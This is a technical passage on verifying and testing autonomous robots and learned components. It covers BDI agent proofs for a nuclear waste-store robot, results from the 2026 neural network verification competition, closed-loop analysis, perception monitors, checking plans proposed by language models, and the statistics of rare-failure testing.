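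Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing deadline and point to earlier work on vehicle platoons as a possible solution. In a platoon, vehicles follow a leader closely under automatic control. Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check the decisions of an agent that joins and leaves a platoon. To check deadlines, they also extracted a model of the agent's code for a tool that can represent time.

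A larger problem is that the agent's beliefs can differ from the facts. The Safe-ROS agent adds the belief "stopped" immediately after it sends the command, without waiting for a sensor to confirm it. If the brakes failed, the agent would still believe it had stopped, and the property would still hold while the robot rolled into a container. The agent's only plan also never removes this belief. Unless other code removes it, a robot that stops, drives on and gets too close again satisfies the property immediately, because it still believes it has stopped.

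A better design would add the belief only when the wheel sensors read zero. The proof would then need an explicit assumption that the brakes and sensors work, because in a random environment the wheels might never stop. The result would look weaker, but an assessor could see what it depended on and ask for tests of the brakes.

The published excerpt of the verification environment raises a further doubt, because the only belief it generates is "stopped". A requirement of the form "if the robot is too close, then it stops" is automatically true if the robot never gets too close. If the rest of the environment never generates "too close" either, the agent's plan never ran during the search, and an agent with no plans would also have passed. The excerpt omits some of the code, so it isn't enough to tell whether this happened, but the complete code is public. An assessor could delete the agent's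 plan and run AJPF again. If the property still held, the original result did not depend on the plan.

The Dafny proof has a similar weakness, because it applies to a model of the interceptor and not to the Python program on the robot. In the model, a stop request remains active until a "false" message arrives. In the text, however, Benjumea and colleagues say that normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive. The excerpt of the supervisor's code only sends "true". If the interceptor works like the model and no other code sends "false", the robot never moves again after its first stop, which is inconvenient but safe. If it works as the text describes, the robot may start moving because the supervisor has crashed and stopped sending messages, a case the three proofs do not cover.

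In the Dafny model, the stop message also does not immediately send a command to the wheels, because the interceptor sends a zero speed only when the next speed command arrives. If the navigation software crashed while the robot was moving and sent no more commands, the interceptor would not send the zero. The motors might have their own timeout for this situation, but that would be another assumption to verify.

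The supervisor and the navigation software also shared a computer and a laser scanner, so they could fail together. The supervisor ran outside ROS and used a different programming language, which gives some protection against shared programming mistakes. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should use separate hardware and redundant sensors.

The Safe-ROS paper presents the system as a proof of concept and states that its guarantees apply mainly to the supervisor's internal decisions. It also says that a hardware cut-off could do the job of this agent, which has only one plan. A verified agent would be more useful for responses that simple hardware cannot provide, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

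### What a regulator may infer

AJPF's developers propose to verify that an agent never chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe. Proving that it never causes harm would, they argue, require an exact model of the real world, which no one can build. They compare their approach to how people judge one another, since we generally accept that someone acted safely if they competently made the safest choice on the information they had. Safety assessments of aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, but engineers can examine an agent's goals and choices in detail.

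This is a good argument for checking the agent's choices, but it gives little reason to rely on that check alone. Human pilots also have their eyesight tested before they start work. A search robot might leave a collapsed building because it believes the building is empty, while a survivor lies under rubble where its sensors cannot detect her. The robot decided correctly by the developers' standard, but the operator still needs to know how often it will miss someone.

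If the property is not trivially true and the search finishes, a regulator can conclude that the checked program satisfies the property for every sequence of beliefs that the environment allows. For a decision layer with readable plans, this is stronger evidence than any practical number of tests. It can also rule out a class of causes when something goes wrong. If the robot does something the proof excludes, an investigator can look for a false assumption, a different version of the software or a fault in the tools.

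The proof does not provide a failure rate for the machine. If a verified supervisor has to stop the robot and its scanner misses one obstacle in 1,000, the supervisor will fail at least once in every 1,000 times it is needed, however good its logic is. In the earlier SIL example, the emergency stop could fail at most once in 500 demands, so the scanner would use up half the allowance, leaving the rest for the brakes, wiring and computer.

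An applicant can divide the remaining work by following the signal from the sensors to the brakes. Sensor tests have to show how often the agent's beliefs are right, timing analysis has to show that the command arrives soon enough, and brake tests have to show that the robot stops. One of the case studies described by Farrell and colleagues combined formal verification with simulation-based testing for a robot that hands a table leg to a person during assembly. The person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure all have to be right before the robot lets go. A proof can show that the robot never lets go unless it believes all three are right, but only tests can show whether it reads them correctly.

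Benjumea and colleagues note that UK nuclear operators or regulators would also have to accept the tools, AJPF and Dafny, before anyone could use the system in practice. AJPF currently runs only on Java 8, released in 2014, so an applicant would have to maintain that version for as long as the robot's plans might need rechecking. Existing standards offer limited help in deciding whether to accept such tools. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most standards contain little, if anything, about autonomy or uncertainty.

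## Verifying learned perception and control

A proof about an agent's decisions takes its beliefs as given, and many of those beliefs come from neural networks. A network may also set a speed or a steering angle directly. The verification problem has the same form in both cases. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The engineers have to show that

**for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y**

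or find an input for which it doesn't. A proof has to cover all of X, even when it contains infinitely many inputs.

### Bounding a small network by hand

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the fixed numbers and constants, which are the network's parameters.

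Suppose the waste-store robot has a tiny network that turns the distance d to the nearest container, in metres, into a speed v in metres per second:

```
h1 = ReLU(d - 0.5)
h2 = ReLU(d - 1.5)
v  = h1 - h2
```

The robot stands still at 0.5 metres, speeds up as the distance grows, and drives at 1 m/s from 1.5 metres onwards. The engineers want to prove that it does not exceed 1 m/s at any distance from 0.5 to 2.5 metres.

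The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Over these distances, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible v is then 2 − 0 = 2 and the smallest is 0 − 1 = −1. No real output can fall outside this range, but it is too wide to prove the speed limit. The true range is 0 to 1. The method treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same distance. h1 reaches 2 only at 2.5 metres, where h2 is 1. In a deep network, every layer can widen the range further in this way. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

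A better method bounds each unit with a straight line. The first unit always equals d − 0.5 here, and the second is never less than d − 1.5. So v is at most (d − 0.5) − (d − 1.5) = 1, which proves the limit. The second unit is also never less than 0, but using that bound instead gives only v ≤ d − 0.5, which allows 2 m/s again. Much of a modern tool's work is finding good lines for thousands of units at once.

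### Exact methods and ACAS Xu

An exact method splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on (its input is positive) or off. Up to 1.5 metres, the robot's second unit is off and v = d − 0.5, which is at most 1. Beyond 1.5 metres, both units are on and v is exactly 1. Two units give at most four cases, but 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one. The problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026), so no known method avoids explosive running times in the worst case.

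The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 networks of 300 units each to produce its turn advice. Each network takes five inputs describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. A property to verify might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear constraints to ReLU units and splits a unit into cases only when necessary. The ten properties they wrote for these networks are still in use.

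*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per check. Three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for most of them. It proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that an engineer can use to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

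### What the 2026 competition could and could not solve

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with splitting into cases, decided 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. This share somewhat overstates the field's ability, because the entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track and almost a third of the problems concern one very small type of network that screens sentences. Without those problems, the share is 91 per cent. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, so the share does not measure progress since then.

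The winner's results on eight of the benchmarks varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence screening (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
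| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems change only a single pixel, but it left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply their internal values by one another, and straight lines give only loose bounds on a product. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to trust without confirmation, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples,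 so a wrong answer of "safe" would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Collins Aerospace's remaining-life benchmark is closest to what a regulator might want. Its inputs are physically meaningful sensor readings, so engineers can write properties that matter. Some properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift steadily, and others require it to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Each of the 62 problems was answered by several tools.

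Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network trained this way correctly classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0 per cent of the set, a tool could also prove that the classification would stay correct if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent, which is too inaccurate for avoiding pedestrians even when the correct classifications can be verified.

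An assessor also has to trust the tool. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many of the algorithms are designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may differ on the robot's hardware. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main track, although its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ladner and colleagues want solvers eventually to output their proofs. A much simpler program could then check the proofs, so an assessor would not need to trust the person or AI that wrote the solver.

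### Network, vehicle and time together

The tiny speed network's output changes the distance, which becomes the network's next input. The proof about the network therefore doesn't establish where the robot ends up. Closed-loop analysis bounds the network's output and the robot's motion together over time.

Suppose the robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from a container and resets its speed every half second. It must never drive to within 50 cm. At these distances the network gives v = d − 0.5, so the speed is between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. An analysis that keeps only ranges has to allow for the nearest robot going at the highest speed and the furthest at the lowest:

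| Time | Distance if the analysis keeps only ranges | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00–1.20 m | 1.00–1.20 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.65–0.95 m | 0.75–0.85 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.425–0.875 m | 0.625–0.675 m |

The robot is safe, but after one second the analysis can no longer rule out a violation. Substituting the speed into the equation of motion gives a new distance of 0.5d + 0.25, where d is the current distance, so the new distance is at least 0.5 whenever d is. At each step, the estimated range of distances grows by half, while the true range halves.

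Tools avoid this by carrying the relationship between distance and speed forward. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines the straight-line bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the vehicle's motion. It was one of four tools applied to 12 closed-loop problems in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes. The safe gap is 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at 30 m/s. The network acts every tenth of a second for five seconds, so the analysis has to pass the set of possible states through it 50 times.

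These problems involve small networks, short periods and narrow starting conditions. In the car problem, the analysis assumes each car's starting speed is known to within 0.2 m/s. An applicant would need to cover the whole operational design domain with similarly narrow sets of starting conditions, and each extra quantity multiplies the number of sets. In another problem, on vertical aircraft collision avoidance, the pilot can respond to some advice in more than one way, so the analysis has to follow each response.

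Real machines also have dynamics that nobody knows exactly. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The vehicle uses sonar to follow a pipe or cable on the seabed, without GPS and in currents that push it off course. Researchers verified both the networks that label the sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop. To allow for uncertainty about the surroundings, they computed reachable states while the vehicle was running. This is a reasonable response to an unknown current, but it means that part of the proof is done during operation instead of at the approval stage.

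### Perception has no formula to check against

For the speed network, X was a range of distances. For a camera, engineers want X to be every picture with a pedestrian in the road, but nobody can write that as a condition on pixels. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) call this an open challenge in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists. They also thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. The competition results make that seem too pessimistic for small control networks, but verifying a camera network would still require a formal definition of a pedestrian, however fast the solver.

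Researchers usually substitute a property they can write down. They take a photograph with a known label and require the network to give the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly. The difference can be very small. In one competition benchmark, a camera moves slightly in an indoor scene, and the best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers in 20 millionths of a second.

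A more ambitious approach puts a second network in front of the first to act as the camera. This generator makes a picture from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that vary the scene. Engineers can then require that the perception network report roughly the distance that went into the picture. This turns a statement about the world into a statement about those numbers, which is the form required for a proof. The best tools decided 20 of 21 such problems, some with networks of up to 68 million parameters. But the results cover only the pictures that the generator can make, and someone still has to show that a real camera never produces pictures that differ in important ways.

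For most perception, then, the argument has to rely on data. Engineers list the conditions in the operational design domain and check that they have enough pictures of each combination. With four levels of light, five camera distances, six degrees of rust, and wet or dry surfaces, the waste store has 240 combinations, which require 12,000 test pictures at 50 each. Engineers then measure the error rate for each combination, because a network with a good average may still fail in one dark aisle. AMLAS, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe, and the "learning assurance" of the EU's aviation regulator EASA both organise this kind of evidence.

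An error rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the error rate in another. The traffic-sign benchmark includes a network trained on German signs, which recognised 96.5 per cent of German signs in tests. It recognised 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the testers had removed the types of sign that the German set lacks. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times as high as on German ones. An applicant who had specified the domain as "road signs", without saying where, could have quoted the 96.5 per cent figure in good faith.

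Using several frames of the same object also helps less than it would if misses were independent. A network that misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames would then miss her in three consecutive frames only once in a million. But a shadow that hides her in the first frame is probably still there in the next two, which makes three consecutive misses more likely than that.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

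A monitor can easily check whether the speed network's input is within the set covered by its proof, because that set is simply the distances between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. Checking pictures requires a more sophisticated method. One common detector records how the network's inner units respond to the training pictures and measures how much each new response differs from those. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the detector signals the agent not to rely on the network's answer, and the robot might stop or request human input.

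A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. If the robot takes 2,000 pictures in a shift and 10 are unfamiliar, the detector will raise about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. An operator who gets that many false alarms is likely to soon stop checking them.

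Some failures don't depend on the threshold. An unfamiliar object may be made of familiar parts, such as a ladder lying flat among painted floor lines, and produce an ordinary response inside the network. A detector can also judge correctly whether a picture is unfamiliar without showing whether the network will misread it. The German network reads most Chinese signs correctly although they are unfamiliar, while some of the German signs it misreads may look normal. The most serious problem is that engineers have to collect unfamiliar pictures to measure the 95 per cent, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of. I would not expect a regulator to put much weight on such a figure without knowing how the engineers chose the pictures.

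Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that formal methods can contribute more by modelling monitors and safety wrappers than by modelling the network. They also observe that safety is a property of the whole system, and that there is no settled way to derive it from one component's measured performance. The laser scanner can stop the robot in front of a ladder without identifying it as a ladder. This works for solid obstacles, but a second sensor cannot read a road sign or recognise rust.

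### Why language models escape exhaustive checking

The vision transformers on which α,β-CROWN failed in 77 cases have two or three layers. A language model with a billion parameters is more than ten thousand times as large. Its inputs make verification harder still, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, an instruction of 100 fragments can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. The model then generates its answer one fragment at a time, often with some randomness, and takes each fragment as input before generating the next, so it has a closed loop of its own. Even if a solver could handle all this, the engineers would still have to define Y, the set of all texts that amount to a safe plan.

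Some researchers check the outputs instead. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to generated text, using a temporal logic that can express probabilities. Any such search has to be bounded, because a reply of three fragments, with 50,000 choices for each, has 125 trillion possible versions.

Proofs can also cover a small network used as a safeguard for a large one. In the sentence-screening benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the results, for example to spot users asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each problem, X is the smallest box that contains the numbers for various rewordings of a sentence. The two best tools in 2026 decided all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them they found a point in the box that the small network misclassifies. Such a point may not correspond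 to any sentence a person could write. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

When a language model proposes plans for a machine, it is more practical to verify each plan than to verify the model, as was done with the Perseverance rover. The checker has to examine only the proposed plan, not every plan the model could write. It can reject any action that isn't on the permitted list, trace the route on the map, calculate the clearance from every container, and add up the battery use. If the plan fails, the checker can return the reason and request another plan. A check is more useful if it draws on information that the model did not use, such as the ground-level pictures that led JPL's engineers to change one of the Mars routes.

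Even when every plan is checked, safety still depends on the quality of the planner. Suppose a checker passes every good plan and one in 100 dangerous plans. If 20 per cent of the model's proposals are dangerous, about one accepted plan in 400 will be dangerous. If an update raises that share to 90 per cent and the system keeps generating plans until one passes, about one accepted plan in 12 will be dangerous with the same checker. At present, the only way to measure how often a model proposes dangerous plans is to run it many times and count them.

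## Simulation, testing and the statistics of rare failures

Engineers who test an agent by running it need enough runs to exercise the ways it can behave, and enough to support a claim about how rarely it fails. In a safety-critical system, either requirement can mean far more runs than anyone can carry out.

### Counting the paths through an agent

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many paths a BDI program contains. A path is one complete sequence of actions, including which of them failed. Most BDI systems respond to a failed plan by trying another plan for the same goal, so a path may include several failures before a success.

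Suppose the waste-store robot has two plans for inspecting a row, one for each aisle. Each plan has three actions separated by two sub-goals, first reaching the row and then surveying the containers. Each sub-goal has two plans of its own, with one action each. The program has only 14 actions.

A sub-goal with the one-action plans *a* and *b* can succeed in four ways: *a* works, *b* works, *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. It can fail in two ways, because both plans must fail and either can come first. For a tree of this shape, Winikoff and Cranefield's equations for the numbers of successful paths (S) and failed paths (F) reduce to:

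```
One-action plan:        S = 1
                        F = 1
Goal with two plans:    S(goal) = 2 × S(plan) × (1 + F(plan))
                        F(goal) = 2 × F(plan)²
Plan with two           S(plan) = S(goal)²
sub-goals:              F(plan) = 1 + (F(goal) + S(goal)) × (1 + S(goal))
```

In the last line, the 1 stands for a failure of the plan's first action. The rest counts failures at either sub-goal or at the action after it. Working upwards from the one-action plans gives:

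| Part of the program | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| One-action plan | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-goal | 2 × 1 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 2 × 1² = 2 |
| Plan for inspecting the row | 4² = 16 | 1 + (2 + 4) × (1 + 4) = 31 |
| Goal of inspecting the row | 2 × 16 × (1 + 31) = 1,024 | 2 × 31² = 1,922 |

The program's 14 actions produce 2,946 paths. With one more layer of goals, it has 62 actions and about 25 trillion paths. A simulator running one path per second would need nearly 780,000 years to cover them.

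Almost all of these paths exist because the agent tries again after a failure. Without retries, the 62-action program would have only 742 paths. But retries also make the agent reliable. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, each action fails 5 per cent of the time, and retries cut the chance that the agent misses its top-level goal from 72 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Testing is difficult because there are very many failing paths and the agent seldom takes any of them.

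These trees are tidier than real programs. To check whether that mattered, Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed an agent with 57 goals that managed business processes at the carmaker Daimler. The agent had about 10¹² to 10²¹ paths, depending on how many actions they assumed in each plan.

Covering every path is a strict standard that few software testers try to meet. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) uses a weaker one, branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. This is close to what DO-178C requires at level B.

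| Actions in the program | Tests to cover every path | Tests to cover every branch |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 |
| 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 776 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 |

A team could run all the tests in the right-hand column. However, Winikoff describes branch coverage as a minimum, and it is a weak one for agents because their behaviour depends on what has already happened. Tests that run each of the waste-store robot's five plans once could block the main aisle in one run and drain the battery in another without revealing that the robot gets stuck when both happen together. Model checking would find this fault but would not cover the sensors, wheels or floor.

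### Choosing scenarios

To test those parts, engineers usually put the agent in a simulated world and run scenarios, which are short situations with a defined start, such as "the robot meets a ladder while carrying out a battery-low return". Some scenarios come from hazard analysis. For a drone that inspects mines, Farrell and colleagues list hazards such as flying too close to a surface and losing the radio signal. The drone's developers used a simulator that models mines and obstacles, including people. Other scenarios come from accident reports, recordings of normal operation and programs that search for situations where the agent fails.

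Engineers usually outline a scenario first and set the details later. The outline "A ladder blocks the aisle" does not specify the ladder's position, the robot's speed or the lighting. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 1,000 tests, so engineers often draw the values at random and record which combinations they have covered.

Choosing scenarios deliberately also reduces the number of simulated runs needed to find rare failures. Suppose a ladder lies in the robot's way on one trip in 1,000, and the robot hits it in 5 of 1,000 simulated encounters. The estimated rate of ladder collisions is 0.005 × 0.001, or five per million trips. Simulating ordinary trips would take about a million runs to produce the same five collisions. The method requires knowing how often ladders appear, and any error in that figure causes a proportional error in the estimate. It also gives no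 information about puddles if nobody wrote a scenario with a puddle.

The simulator may be wrong. If it models only dry floors, the simulated robot will stop within 17.5 cm from half a metre per second in every run, although the real robot needs 30 cm on the wet floor described earlier. An applicant can check for such errors by repeating some physical tests in the simulator and comparing details such as stopping distances and the share of obstacles the scanner misses. The final success rate is a poor basis for comparison because two errors may cancel out. If the engineers adjust the simulator to match the physical tests, they need new physical tests to check its predictions.

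### Three methods applied to a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies proof, simulation and physical experiment to the table-leg handover mentioned earlier, in which a robot should let go of the leg only if its sensors indicate that the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. It sets target success rates of 95 per cent for factory use and 60 per cent for a research prototype.

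They first used the probabilistic model checker Prism. Assuming that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time, they calculated a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent. Then they ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, where it succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts. The simulated robot often dropped the leg, a failure the formal model did not include. Finally, after some practice, ten volunteers each took the leg from the real robot ten times, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded.

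The proof was too optimistic for two reasons. The model left out dropped legs, and it let the sensors take new readings until they all agreed or 100 seconds had passed, so a single bad reading hardly mattered. In the experiments, a sensor that misjudged the person usually ruined the whole attempt. The simulator was too pessimistic because it dropped the leg 20 per cent of the time, while the real robot did so in only 3 of 100 separate trials. The simulator also failed to reproduce the sensor faults that caused most of the real failures.

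Webster and colleagues then corrected both models using the failure rates from the experiments. The simulator's success rate rose to 87.8 per cent over 500 runs, and the formal model's fell to 88.0 per cent. By all three methods, the robot now met the 60 per cent target but missed the 95 per cent one, whereas according to the first proof it had met both.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The formal model's final figure is essentially the product of four success rates: 0.929 for the pressure sensor, 0.969 for the location sensor, 0.98 for the grip and 0.998 for the motion planner. The first three came from the same experiments that the model was supposed to corroborate. The experimental figure is also uncertain, because 88 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 94 per cent. Experiments with a new group of volunteers would have tested the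 corrected models independently.

The disagreements were more useful. In one of the 500 simulations, the control code crashed because the motion planner did not respond in time. If the real robot crashes as often, 100 experiments have an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault (0.998¹⁰⁰). The experiments also exposed a gap in the simulations. One requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 cm of the person, but the simulated person never came that close, so no simulation tested it. The formal model did not include speeds or distances.

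None of the experiments tested the most obvious safety requirement, that the robot must not let go when the person isn't ready, because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulator tested it 53 times and found no violation. But its check treated the person as ready whenever the sensors reported that they were, so it could not detect a robot that let go because a sensor was wrong.

### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

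Testing a handover 100 times is enough to distinguish 88 per cent from 100 per cent. Safety-critical claims concern much rarer failures. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim that the rate is below λ with 95 per cent confidence, the applicant needs a clean run so long that a system with rate λ would achieve it at most 5 per cent of the time. If α is that 5 per cent, then e^(−λT) ≤ α, which gives

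**T ≥ −ln(α)/λ**

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the system needs to run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures that the applicant wants to claim.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's emergency stop fails at most once in 500 demands | About 1,500 demands |
| A function fails less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
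| A car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft function fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Engineers could test the emergency stop 1,500 times in a few weeks. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 342,000 years to accumulate the required flight time, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 342 years.

The figure for cars comes from a 2016 report by RAND, an American research institute, which used the death rate for human drivers in the United States. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND concluded that showing a rate this low could take hundreds of years of test driving. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would cover 275 million miles in about 12.5 years, but that distance would be enough only if nobody died. After one death, the fleet would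 have to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after ten, about 1.6 billion.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) collects three estimates of the miles required: 5 billion from RAND to show a 20 per cent improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50 per cent, and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9 per cent. According to the paper, all three used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Better statistics can correct these estimates but cannot make up for too little driving data.

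Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that no statistical method can establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs without an impractical amount of testing. One proposed method was to record how the failure rate falls as developers fix faults, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli showed that this would still take too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write two versions of the program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 per cent of one version's failures coincide with the other's, the rate is a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli questioned the assumption of independence, and testing it directly would mean waiting for joint failures, which are as rare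 as the failures whose rate is in question. An applicant who multiplies the failure rates of an agent and its safety supervisor relies on the same assumption.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish ultra-high dependability for software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of dependability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". If an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees T hours without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of surviving another t hours at T/(T + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 per cent. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

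Ten thousand computers, each running a simulator 100 times faster than real time, could simulate the 3 billion hours in about four months. But the applicant would then have to show that the simulator includes every cause of failure that occurs at least once per billion hours, which is as hard as the original problem.

### Crediting earlier evidence

The calculation above ignores everything except the clean run, although an applicant may also have proofs, reviews and a record of careful development. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include this evidence without claiming too much for it. The assessor states only one prior belief: a probability θ that the true failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal g. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. If the system meets the goal, its rate is exactly g, and if it doesn't, its rate is just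 above the claimed limit p, where the fault is hardest to notice. To reach confidence c that the rate is at most p, the system needs a failure-free run of

**T ≥ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − g)**

For modest claims, the prior evidence helps a lot. Suppose an assessor wants 95 per cent confidence in a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours and is already 90 per cent sure that the system is ten times better than that. The necessary run falls from 30,000 hours to about 8,300. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, the results are much less encouraging:

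| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours still needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.3 billion |
| 90 per cent | 830 million |
| 94 per cent | 214 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

If the applicant can run only 10,000 hours of testing, the prior confidence has to be 94.99996 per cent. The assessor must in effect believe the claim before the test begins. The method shows how much of the claim depends on other evidence, so it doesn't refute Butler and Finelli. For civil aircraft software, that other evidence comes mostly from the DO-178C process.

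### What an update does to the record

All these hours must come from the same software in the same conditions. An update may remove a fault or add one, and nobody can tell which from the old version's clean record. Suppose an update has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the failure rate unchanged and a 1 per cent chance of making it 100 times higher. The expected rate then nearly doubles (0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99). A fleet that drives 5 million miles a month would need 55 months to collect 275 million miles, and few developers would go that long without updating their software.

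If a developer makes a small change, such as editing one screen message, and can show that the driving software is identical, the miles already recorded still count. The developer can't make a comparable argument for a retrained neural network. Replaying old recordings through the new version is a good way to find new mistakes in perception, but it is less reliable for testing driving decisions because the recorded traffic does not react. If the new version brakes earlier, for example, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording.

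Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss "bootstrapping", in which confidence increases as a fleet accumulates miles without a crash. By the simple calculation above, a fleet with 10 million clean miles has a 91 per cent chance of completing another million without a failure, so its operator can justify a small extension more easily than a large one. Each software update makes the existing record weaker evidence for the next extension, and how much of the record still counts partly depends on the limits regulators place on updates.

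### What robotaxi mileage can show

Driverless robotaxis now supply far more data than test fleets did in 2016, when the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars up to the end of January 2025, comparing their crashes with estimates for human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range of 87 to 99 per cent.

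Waymo's own staff wrote the study. The crash records come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, so outside researchers can count the crashes themselves, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The human benchmark also needs scrutiny, because people do not report every minor crash and city streets differ from the national average.

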